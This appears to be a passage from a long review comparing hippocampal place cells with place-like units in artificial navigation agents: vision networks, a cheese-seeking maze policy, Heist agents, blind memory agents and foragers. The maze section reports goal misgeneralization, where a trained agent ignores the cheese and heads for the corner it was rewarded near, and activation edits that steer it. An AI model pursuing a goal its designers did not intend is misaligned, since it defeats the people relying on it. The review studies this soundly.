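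In the most detailed review, the reviewer argues that the resemblance is poor. Few of the networks' units were tuned to place but not to heading, whereas many hippocampal place cells depend little on heading in open spaces. The border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, unlike many border cells in animals. The reviewer also found the measures of place tuning unclear and apparently less strict than those neuroscientists use, such as spatial information.

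Animal experiments in which the cues change are even harder to explain by views alone. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, head-direction cells rotate their preferred directions together, including cells whose preferred direction faces away from the landmark. If each cell responded only to its own piece of the scene, the cells for the unchanged part should have kept their preferred directions. Another reviewer noted that place cells can keep their fields in the dark, where a vision network would receive the same black image everywhere and could not tell locations apart.

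That reviewer also suspected that the virtual room made the task easy, because its walls had bold patterns that differed from view to view. The reviewer doubted, too, that a rat sees well enough for these networks to be suitable models of its visual system. A third reviewer asked about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire at many points arranged in a regular triangular lattice. Luo and colleagues did not look for grid-like units. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that developed both grid-like and place-like units while learning only to predict its next observation. A network can therefore develop grid-like units without any information about location, but this one had to learn them from sequences of experience, so it does not show that random connections would be enough.

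Vision influences place cells in one way that we would expect from the by-product account. Tanni and colleagues recorded 629 place cells in five rats and rebuilt in virtual reality what each rat saw along its path. The faster the view changed, the faster place-cell activity changed (correlation of 0.60). Near walls, where the view changes quickly, fields were smaller and more numerous. Tanni and colleagues add that place cells also form in rodents born blind, so they expect the other senses to contribute in the same way.

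Luo and colleagues also object to treating place cells as a distinct type of cell, and a recent analysis partly supports this objection. According to *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells*, earlier estimates of the share of place cells ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, but in familiar environments every neuron recorded in the dorsal CA1 of mice was one. If that is right, CA1 has no special subset of place cells and no other active cells that could take over their function, so the exclusion test has no obvious counterpart there.

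### The reply to the reviewers

Luo and colleagues replied that the reviewers had misread their aim, which was to show that a system with no spatial purpose can meet the published criteria. They argued that researchers who announce a new spatial cell type should first rule out this simpler explanation. They were not proposing a model of the hippocampus and would not expect an object-recognition network to reproduce everything that place cells do.

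One reviewer objected that fitting a decoder to positions turns an object-recognition network into a spatial one. Luo and colleagues answered that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that the decoding also worked with untrained networks. A simpler answer is that the units were classified without the decoder. To address the other concerns, Luo and colleagues planned to blur the pictures to match rodent eyesight and to repeat the analysis in other environments. The version eLife published with the reviews in August 2024 does not include those experiments.

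The reply is easier to defend than the paper, which concludes that intuitive notions of cell type "should be relegated to history". In a short conference version, Luo and colleagues go further, stating that such units inevitably arise in "general information processing systems like the brain". A null model can show that a criterion is too easy to meet, but not that every cell meets it for the same reason or that the brain makes no use of such cells. Testing these claims would require a network that navigates, as one reviewer suggested, or experiments that change the activity of place cells in animals.

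### Counting units in the untrained network

A count of place-like units in a trained agent means little without the count from the same architecture before training. If 30 of an agent's 50 units are place-like and an untrained copy with random weights has 25, training has produced a net gain of only five. Because this count varies between random networks, the comparison needs several of them, all tested with the same images and criterion. For a recurrent agent, that means replaying the same journeys through every network.

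By this standard, the evidence from the agents described so far is uneven. The number of place-like units that Diekmann and colleagues counted grew with training, so training must have added some of them. But in Liu and Borisyuk's agents, the change in routes could explain part of the improvement in scores.

Training an agent to navigate could change its place-like units without changing their number. It could sharpen their fields, make the fields less dependent on heading, or move them towards the goal, so researchers need to compare the units' activity maps as well as count the units. An agent might also learn to rely on place-like units that existed before training, which researchers can detect only by disturbing those units while the agent navigates.

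## A maze-solving network that tracks cheese and favours a corner

Some of the most thorough experiments that disturb an agent's units during navigation used a network that steers a mouse through a maze to find cheese. The network's input is a picture of the whole maze from above, including the mouse and the cheese. Because the goal is visible, experimenters can move it after training and observe how the network's activity and behaviour change. This would have revealed little in the earlier agents, whose goals were hidden.

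### Cheese in the top-right corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the maze agents to study cases in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They modified Maze, a computer game that generates a new maze for every episode, so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a larger region around that corner, and these agents still favoured the corner.

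Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analysed one of these networks in detail. Its training mazes measured up to 25 by 25 squares, and the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and only one path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner are the same at first and then split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

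The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. In most of the others it headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally it went to neither.

Someone who always predicted that the mouse would go for the cheese would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used three features of each maze and was right 82.4 per cent of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

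The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In an earlier forum post from the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an example. The mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

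The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is odd, because a mouse has to follow the corridors and an efficient agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it. The two distances are closely related, however, and the researchers are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps.

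### Channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer applies small filters to a picture. Each filter is a set of weights that stays the same across the picture. At every position, the layer multiplies these weights by the values in a small patch and adds up the products. The results for each filter form a grid called a channel, in which each position corresponds to a part of the picture.

Suppose a picture is a single row of six squares, with a value of 1 where there is cheese and 0 elsewhere. A filter doubles the value of each square and subtracts the values of its two neighbours. The table shows the resulting channel for two positions of the cheese.

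| Position in the channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in square 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in square 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The peak moves with the cheese because the network applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. Later layers filter the channels of earlier ones, so they can respond to more complicated patterns, but they keep the picture's layout.

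Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid position corresponds to roughly one and a half maze squares in each direction. They moved the cheese, inspected the channels by eye, and found 11 in which the positive activity moved with the cheese. In channel 55, which they studied most closely, activity was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere.

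The count of 11 is weak evidence of what the network learned unless compared with a count from untrained copies, because any channel that responds to the colour of the cheese will follow the cheese around the picture.

The evidence that the network uses these channels is better. When Grietzer set channel 55 to zero, the mouse became slightly but consistently less inclined to seek the cheese, and Turner, Grietzer and colleagues noticed no other change in its behaviour. Mini and colleagues then replaced the activity instead of removing it. They copied the activity of the 11 channels from one maze and inserted it while the network was processing another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

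Across 200 mazes, substituting activity from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry some other information. The remaining 60 per cent of cases with a different cheese position may not be failures, because the new position may have been down the same branch of the fork, and the network often ignores distant cheese.

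On a second measure, averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, inserting activity from a maze with randomly placed cheese into the cheese channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels, chosen at random as a control, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese differed, but the effects were small, and Turner thought them weaker than they should have been if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

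### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a large positive value. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked for each square of a maze, they calculated how likely the network was to choose the correct move at every step of the direct path to that square, and took the geometric mean:

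P = (p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_t)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and p_i is the probability of the correct move at step i. If a path has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is about 0.219 and P is its fourth root, 0.68.

They removed the cheese from the maze for these measurements. Averaged over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 both times. P differs from the mouse's chance of arriving. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.6 per cent at 0.695, though it could still arrive after a few mistakes in both cases.

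The edits worked best for squares near the path to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms they did not find. The edits may also poorly imitate the activity that real cheese produces, since that activity spans many channels and probably several neighbouring positions.

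### The cheese's position and the mouse's position

These channels are goal-tracking rather than place-like, because their activity follows the cheese when it moves and doesn't mark where the mouse is. The table compares three idealised cases: the central unit of a channel that tracks the cheese, the central unit of a channel that tracks the mouse, and a place cell with its field in the middle of the room.

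| Situation | Unit in a cheese-tracking channel | Unit in a mouse-tracking channel | Place cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse in the middle, cheese in a corner | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Mouse in a corner, cheese in the middle | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

If the cheese stayed in the middle of the maze, the cheese-tracking unit would be equally active wherever the mouse went, so an ordinary map of its activity would be flat and the unit's spatial information would be zero. By contrast, the cells in real mice that follow a moved reward fire when the animal itself approaches the reward.

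The unit in the mouse-tracking channel would match the place cell in both situations, but only because the picture is already an allocentric map and the convolutional layers preserve its layout.

Another experiment supports the claim that the cheese signal does not depend on where the mouse is. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese while the mouse was on its starting square, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector at every step, wherever the mouse was. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Subtracting the same vector everywhere could hardly work so well if the cheese's effect on the layer's activity changed greatly as the mouse moved.

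The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so it seems to depend on the position of the cheese and not on the walls. Adding the vector had little effect, perhaps because the network had already detected the cheese.

One reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. A reply defined that motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to the cheese's location. On this definition, changing the apparent position of the cheese also changes the motivation.

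To compare the channels with the brain, it would help to know whether they follow the cheese because it brings reward or only because it is a conspicuous yellow object. In training, the cheese was always both. Langosco and colleagues trained one network with the cheese always on the same square, and the mouse it controls never goes out of its way for cheese elsewhere. If some of that network's channels still follow the cheese, then a channel can track the cheese without treating it as a goal.

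Studying more agents of this kind would strengthen the comparison. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a newer version of the maze in which researchers can adjust the probability that the cheese is placed randomly instead of in its usual corner. They could train networks at several settings and see whether cheese-tracking channels become more common as random placement becomes more likely.

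### The pull of the top-right corner

The network has no memory of earlier steps, so the mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere must come from the network's connections and the current picture, even if the mouse seems to remember where the cheese used to be. A general preference for moving up and right, along with an ability to avoid dead ends, could produce the same tendency without a unit that represents the corner.

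Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether the network simply favours moving up. In one maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability above 80 per cent. They then drew a maze in which the mouse could go up or take a left turn that brought it closer to the goal. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent, so the network's choice depended on where the path led, at least in that maze.

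They also considered whether the corner might be an intermediate goal on the way to the cheese, in which case the mouse should turn towards the cheese once it reaches the corner. But when they put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left, the probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10 per cent. This test again used a single maze.

*Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) describes the clearest intervention on the corner tendency, the "top-right vector". Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze extended further into that part of the picture. Turner therefore changed an ordinary maze so that the mouse could reach a higher square at the top right, and recorded the network's activity for both versions with the mouse at its starting square. He subtracted the original maze's activity from the changed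 maze's and added the difference to the network's activity at later steps.

In the tests on 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector raised the probability that the mouse would turn towards the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not lower that probability. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

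The top-right vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, but it did not always send the mouse to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching it. Vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. A small maze fills only part of the picture, so its top-right corner may lie near the middle of a larger one. The vector may therefore represent an open path at a particular spot in the picture rather than a corner as such.

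One reader of Turner's post offered a similar explanation, that the vector changes what the network perceives but not its preferences. The network would respond as if there were a path to the far top right, and a mouse already drawn in that direction would follow it. This might also explain why subtracting the vector has so little effect, since removing a path that isn't in the maze would change nothing. Turner did not know why subtraction failed.

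The vector shows that activity halfway through the network can influence the agent's tendency to move towards the corner. But it has 32,768 numbers, covering every channel and position, so it does not identify a unit or channel that represents the corner.

### Channels that push the mouse up or right

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) traces part of the tendency to individual channels in the last convolutional layer. The experimenter compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's total activity was 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right. In mazes like those used in training, a total above 30 meant that the path almost certainly led up.

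Outside the training region, the signal became unreliable, but the mouse still followed it. When the total was above 30 at a decision square, the mouse went up about 95 per cent of the time, usually away from the cheese. When channel 73 was highly active, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of those turns led to the corner, not the cheese.

To test whether channel 121 affects behaviour, the experimenter put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and compared the normal network with one with channel 121 fixed at zero. The mouse found the cheese in 40 per cent of mazes with the normal network and 52 per cent with the altered one, so the channel does influence where the mouse goes. The improvement itself is less informative, because the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner, and weakening any upward push would probably have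 helped.

Channels 121 and 73 together could account for much of the corner tendency without a unit that represents the corner. If the network activates "up" where the path to the corner leads up, and "right" where it leads right, the mouse will reach it. How earlier layers compute the direction remains unclear.

Units in channel 121 could also look place-like on an activity map. The channel has high values only around the mouse, so each unit is active when the mouse is in one part of the picture and the channel signals "up". If the route up passes through that part of the maze, the unit's map will show a compact field there, even though the unit only helps move the mouse up.

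Other networks plan whole routes in advance. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* summarises related work as evidence that such an agent performs a bidirectional search, which extends a path from both its start and its end. A unit in a planning network might track the intended route but appear on an activity map to track the agent's position, since the agent soon travels that route.

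### Looking for the cheese in a single picture

Trim and Grayston also examined the network's channels by eye and found none focused on the cheese. In the first convolutional layer, individual channels responded to walls, paths and corners. In a layer of the next block, several channels were active near the mouse, but none had a similar peak at the cheese.

Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in much the same place during training, or that only deeper layers detect it. They cite channel 55 in support of the second explanation, which is also compatible with the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found. Mini and colleagues also used a different method. They moved the cheese and looked for activity that moved with it, which can reveal a weak response that is hard to see in one picture.

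It is unclear whether the channels track the mouse or the cheese. According to the paper's text, they were active near the mouse in the top-right corner, with peaks slightly below it, but according to the figure's caption, they identify the region around the cheese. Moving the mouse while leaving everything else in place would show which one they track.

Trim and Grayston's other method shows that a network can carry information about the cheese without a dedicated channel. They grouped positions in a layer by their activity across all its channels. In the first layer, this separated positions near the mouse and positions near the cheese from those near walls and paths, although no single channel had stood out as responding to the mouse or the cheese. In the layer containing channel 55, the groups were too hard to interpret.

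### Several goals in the same channels

The cheese maze has only one kind of goal, so it cannot show how a network distinguishes between several. Later experiments used Heist, another top-down game, in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and the results differed from those in the maze.

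The experimenters put each of the four objects in turn at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze, moved the agent along the same route each time, and averaged each channel's activity over the whole picture. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. As the agent moved, a channel's activity rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object was present, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers they compared. Some of this similarity is expected, because only one small object changed between runs.

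Changing the overall strength of activity changed the agent's target. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the agent normally took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 per cent of trials.

The activity was strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and it rose to near zero around each object's location after the agent collected the object. When the experimenters set the activity in three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the altered arms after the experimenters swapped the objects, so the activity seems to mark regions worth visiting, whichever object they contain.

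The test with zeroed arms is stronger evidence than the change in overall strength, because zero is within the normal range of activity and the larger shifts may not be. Most of the results come from one network at one stage of training. Its cheese-tracking channels may not be specific to cheese, since the network never had to distinguish cheese from any other goal. Replacing the cheese with an unfamiliar object would show whether channel 55 tracks that object too.

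## Blind agents that store maps in memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that see nothing and can learn a building's layout only by moving through it and remembering what happened. The cheese-seeking network, by contrast, had no memory and received a picture of the whole maze. The blind agents navigated well, and other networks could reconstruct parts of the floor plan from the agents' memories. Wijmans and colleagues did not look for place fields, however, and their results can be explained without them.

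### Finding a point in an unfamiliar house

The agents move through virtual copies of real buildings. In each episode, the simulator gives the agent the coordinates of a goal, for example 5 metres ahead and 2 to the left. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. The agent earns a reward for each step according to how much the step shortens the remaining route, and a bonus for success.

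The agents cannot sense walls, even by touch. At every step, the simulator adds up their movements and gives them their exact position and heading relative to the start, so the difficulty is finding out where the obstacles are. Animals have to track their own movements, which is called path integration, and their errors accumulate.

The agents' recurrent network holds 3,072 values in memory, and Wijmans and colleagues treat each value as a unit. They trained the network in 483 scenes and tested it on 1,008 journeys in 18 new scenes. It reached the goal on 95.1 per cent of these journeys, but almost never did so when its memory was limited to the current step.

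Each agent's efficiency score was the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route it took, averaged over all attempts, with failures counted as zero. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 62.5 per cent. The blind agents averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for an agent with a depth camera and a similar success rate. A simple program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46 per cent, even though it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

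### Following walls and detecting collisions

The blind agents spent most of each episode close to a wall, although the reward favoured speed. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that this is sensible for an agent that can discover obstacles only by bumping into them. Agents they trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned nearly the shortest paths and did not follow walls, but always failed in a new building.

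An agent without touch has to infer a collision from a forward step that moves it less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to judge from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, and it was 98 per cent accurate. A classifier that used only 10 of the 3,072 units was still 96 per cent accurate. On a plot, the activity of those 10 units formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps and two for turns.

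They compare these scores with 50 per cent for random guessing, but if collisions are uncommon, always answering "no collision" would score above 50 per cent. They also report no score for an untrained network on this task. They did not silence the ten units, so it is unclear how much the wall-following depends on them.

To measure how far back the memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues erased all but the agents' most recent observations. Performance kept improving until the agents retained about 1,000 steps, in which they travel 89 metres on average. Erasing memory mid-journey puts an agent in a situation it never encountered in training, which could exaggerate its need for old information. Agents trained with limited memory from the start did perform better under the same limit. But even with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match agents with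 unlimited memory.

### A second agent with the first one's memory

In the best-known experiment, an agent travels from a start to a goal in a building that is new to it. A second agent of the same design, also new to the building, then receives a copy of the first agent's final memory and makes the same journey. The second agent is trained separately to use such memories, and its training does not affect the first agent.

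The second agents scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. Part of this gain came from the choice of journeys, since the second agents attempted only those that the first had completed. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained two control groups. One started with an empty memory, and the other with a memory from an untrained network that had been moved along the first agent's route. Both groups scored 13 points less than the agents given a trained agent's memory. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one, so the useful part of the trained agent's memory must come from learning.

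The memory was just as useful for travelling back from the goal to the start, and it also allowed shortcuts. In 216 episodes that the team labelled by hand, 62 per cent of the first agents' routes included at least one excursion, a detour that roughly forms a loop. The excursions averaged 101 steps, and the second agents skipped many of them.

The second agent also crossed floor that the first agent had not. When the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on it, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unexplored space. But 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, so many of these shortcuts may only have cut corners. The second agent had also trained in hundreds of scenes and may have learned for itself which parts of a house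 are usually open.

Wijmans told Georgia Tech (2023) that the result of the training "was mapping". The paper uses "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. It acknowledges that this falls short of the cognitive map that O'Keefe and Nadel defined in 1978, which lets an animal reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is. The second agents travelled only between the two ends of the original journey. In most tests they received their position at every step, though they could often complete journeys of up to 5 metres without it. A remembered chain of passable points, with the loops removed, might be enough to produce this behaviour.

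### Reading the floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a multilayer decoder network to predict a floor plan of the building from the agent's final memory. The decoder marked each small square within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited as open floor or not. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true plans by the total area that either one covered. If a decoder marks 100 squares as floor, 100 squares really are floor, and 49 squares are in both sets, the sets together cover 151 squares, so the score is 49/151, or about 32 per cent.

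The trained agents' memories gave an average score of 32.5 per cent in new buildings, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from untrained networks. In the example, a score of 12.5 per cent would mean about 22 shared squares instead of 49.

Another decoder estimated where the agent had been a given number of steps earlier. The control decoder received the memory from a different journey. The table lists the main results with their comparisons.

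| What the decoder estimated | Trained agent's memory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last action caused a collision | 98% correct | 50% by random guessing |
| Position 100 steps earlier | Error of 1.0 metre | Error of 3.2 metres with memory from another journey |
| Floor plan, blind agent | 32.5% overlap | 12.5% with an untrained network |
| Floor plan, agent with a depth camera | 40.1% overlap | 42.9% with an untrained network |

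Some of the detail in the plans comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall because it had learned that houses have corridors. The control decoder could also learn this, so the 20-point difference must come from the memories.

For agents with a depth camera, the untrained network gave slightly better plans by this score. On a second measure, which gives floor and obstacles equal weight, the trained network scored higher, at 61.8 per cent against 53.1. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows easier solutions, so the agent does not need to build a map.

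### Position without place fields

A decoder can recover position from a network in which no unit has a place field. For example, two units are enough in a room 10 metres square if unit X's activity rises steadily from 0 at the west wall to 1 at the east wall, and unit Y's rises steadily from 0 at the south wall to 1 at the north wall. Multiplying both activities by 10 gives the agent's exact position in metres, although each unit's activity map is an even slope rather than a place field.

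| Metres from the west and south walls | Unit X | Unit Y | Unit Z: X + Y − 1.6, or zero if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Unit Z is place-like because it is active only in the north-east corner. But removing it would leave the decoding just as accurate, because X and Y already provide the same information. On its own, it would show only whether the agent was in that corner. Place-like units and decodable position can therefore each occur without the other.

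The spatial information score does not reliably distinguish the two cases. If we treat unit X's activity as a firing rate and assume the agent spends equal time everywhere, the unit scores about 0.28 bits per spike. That would pass the 0.25 threshold used in some rodent studies, but not the stricter one.

The blind agents receive their own position as coordinates, in the same graded form as X and Y, so their current position should be easy to decode whether or not they have place-like units. They need memory only for their past positions and the floor plan.

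Which kind of unit develops may depend on how the rest of the system decodes position. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, a network learned to track its position through a fixed decoder modelled on the localized firing of place cells, and its output units became place-like. Nothing in the blind agents requires position to be encoded in this localized form.

Position can be decodable without being used for navigation, as the untrained vision networks showed. Erasing the blind agents' old memories impaired navigation, so the policy does use something it has stored. But the erasure removes everything older than a certain number of steps, and the agent might have needed only its route and the walls it had hit, rather than a map. The transplant does not show that the first agent used a map either, because the second agent learns how to read the memory and is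 in effect another decoder, with movement as its output. A more direct test would be to alter the part of the first agent's memory that encodes walls so that it represents one that does not exist, and see whether the agent avoids it.

### Single units, populations and forgotten detours

Only the collision results concern single units, and those units respond to collisions rather than places. The evidence on past positions, floor plans and shortcuts comes from the memory as a whole. The blind agents may therefore remember similar things to an animal while their single units respond differently. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about place cells.

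Any place-like units the agents have may also behave differently from place cells, because an agent's coordinates reset every episode and it has no landmarks. A unit tied to the point 3 metres ahead of the start would be active in a different room each episode. Place cells in a familiar room usually keep their fields from one visit to the next.

The second comparison with the brain is whether the agent's memory favours information useful for the task. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that it does, because their decoders were worse at recovering positions from excursions than from the rest of the route. However, they divided each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. An excursion loops back, so the agent often ends up close to places it visited on the way round, which makes the same error a larger percentage of the distance. For example, a 1-metre error is 20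 per cent for a position 5 metres away and 50 per cent for one 2 metres away.

They also suggest that forgetting partly explains why the second agents skip excursions, although an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would avoid it too.

The hippocampus is also selective, but in a different way. After rats memorised reward sites on the cheeseboard, place fields clustered at those sites, but most CA1 place cells still had fields centred elsewhere on the board. If Wijmans and colleagues are right, the agents instead forget the parts of the route that led nowhere.

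### Foraging in a larger world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see their immediate surroundings but receive no coordinates. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find water and patches of food that temporarily run out, avoid predators, and sleep. Reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Each episode takes place in a new arena.

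The trained agents first looped out from the starting point and back, each time in a new direction. Later they moved more directly between food patches they had already found. Agents without recurrent memory often became trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted linear decoders to the activity of the agent's 512-unit recurrent layer during the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. From the current activity, the decoders could estimate the agent's position relative to the start better than chance, 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. They could not decode position relative to the agent's own body above chance.

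But this position code depended on an extra training task. Besides foraging, the network had to predict its position relative to the start, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this task, decoding of position fell to chance. The agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns hardly changed. Like the quadrant question in Liu and Borisyuk's water maze, the extra task trained units directly to encode position. Wijmans and colleagues' agents had no such task, but they received their position as an input.

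Decoding future positions is harder to interpret than decoding past ones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a shorter article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning. The study compared the decoder's error with the agent's average displacement over the same interval, which is roughly the error of guessing that the agent would stay where it was. One can often beat that guess without knowing any plan. An agent walking east will probably be further east shortly afterwards, and one that is far from the start but keeps returning there will probably be closer to it later. Comparison with a decoder given only the present position and recent movements would show how much the network's activity adds.

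In the blind agents, by contrast, decoders beat chance 10 steps ahead but not over long intervals. Wijmans and colleagues explain that an agent cannot foresee having to turn back, because it would not take a route it knew to be a dead end.

To connect memory with behaviour, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 data points on whether five agents returned to a patch. Agents were more likely to return to patches they had visited recently (coefficient of −0.60 for time since the visit) and patches where they had seen more cows, their food (0.53). These were the two strongest predictors. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators, but this effect was much weaker (−0.09). The model explained only a modest part of the agents' choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12, where 0 means the predictors did not help at all.

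These preferences suggest that the agents remember something about each patch. The effect of recency may simply reflect distance, because a recently visited patch is often nearby and the model did not include distance.

These choices are even less closely connected to the decoded position. The model used the recorded history of each patch rather than the activity of the recurrent units. Its only predictor from the network's position estimate was the estimate's error at each patch, and agents were slightly more likely to return to patches where that error had been larger (0.09).

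Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that decoders for past and future positions gave weight to many of the same units, though the overlap was smaller at 50 steps than at 20. A unit with a large weight need not have a place field, since a decoder for the two-unit room would put all its weight on X and Y.

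## Localized fields from sparse input, sequences and prediction

A network can store its position without any unit having a place field, so the need to keep track of location does not explain why single units become localized. Possible causes are sparse input (only a few units active at a time), memory that generates sequences, learning to predict what comes next, and reward. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) combined sparse input with this kind of memory in an agent that learns from reward. Other researchers have produced localized units in networks that never receive a reward.

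### A maze agent with a simplified hippocampus

Lin and colleagues' maze measures 19 by 19 tiles, with walls on about 15 per cent of them. The walls all look alike, so views from places far apart can be nearly identical. The goal is invisible and stays near the bottom right corner. The agent starts each episode at a random place at least 5 units from the goal and has up to 900 steps to reach it. At each step it moves forward, sidesteps, or turns while moving forward.

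The agent's first-person images pass through a vision network that Lin and colleagues trained beforehand and froze. The agent calculates 16 visual features from the network's output. A feature counts as active only when its value is more than 2.43 standard deviations above its recent average, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time. On average, 0.4 features are active per step, so the agent's memory receives nothing new on at least 60 per cent of steps. This stage represents the dentate gyrus, which sends signals to CA3 and in which only 2 to 5 per cent of the main cells are active in a given environment.

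The memory itself represents CA3. It is a shift register, a row of units along which activity moves one place per step. Each feature has its own row, which follows the rule

x(t+1) = S x(t) + J u(t)

Here x(t) is the list of activities in the row at step t, and u(t) is the feature's current value. S moves every activity one place along and drops the last one, and J adds the feature's value to the first R units. The row has L + R − 1 units. The table shows a four-unit row (L = 3, R = 2) after its feature has been active once with a value of 1.

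| Steps since the feature was active | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
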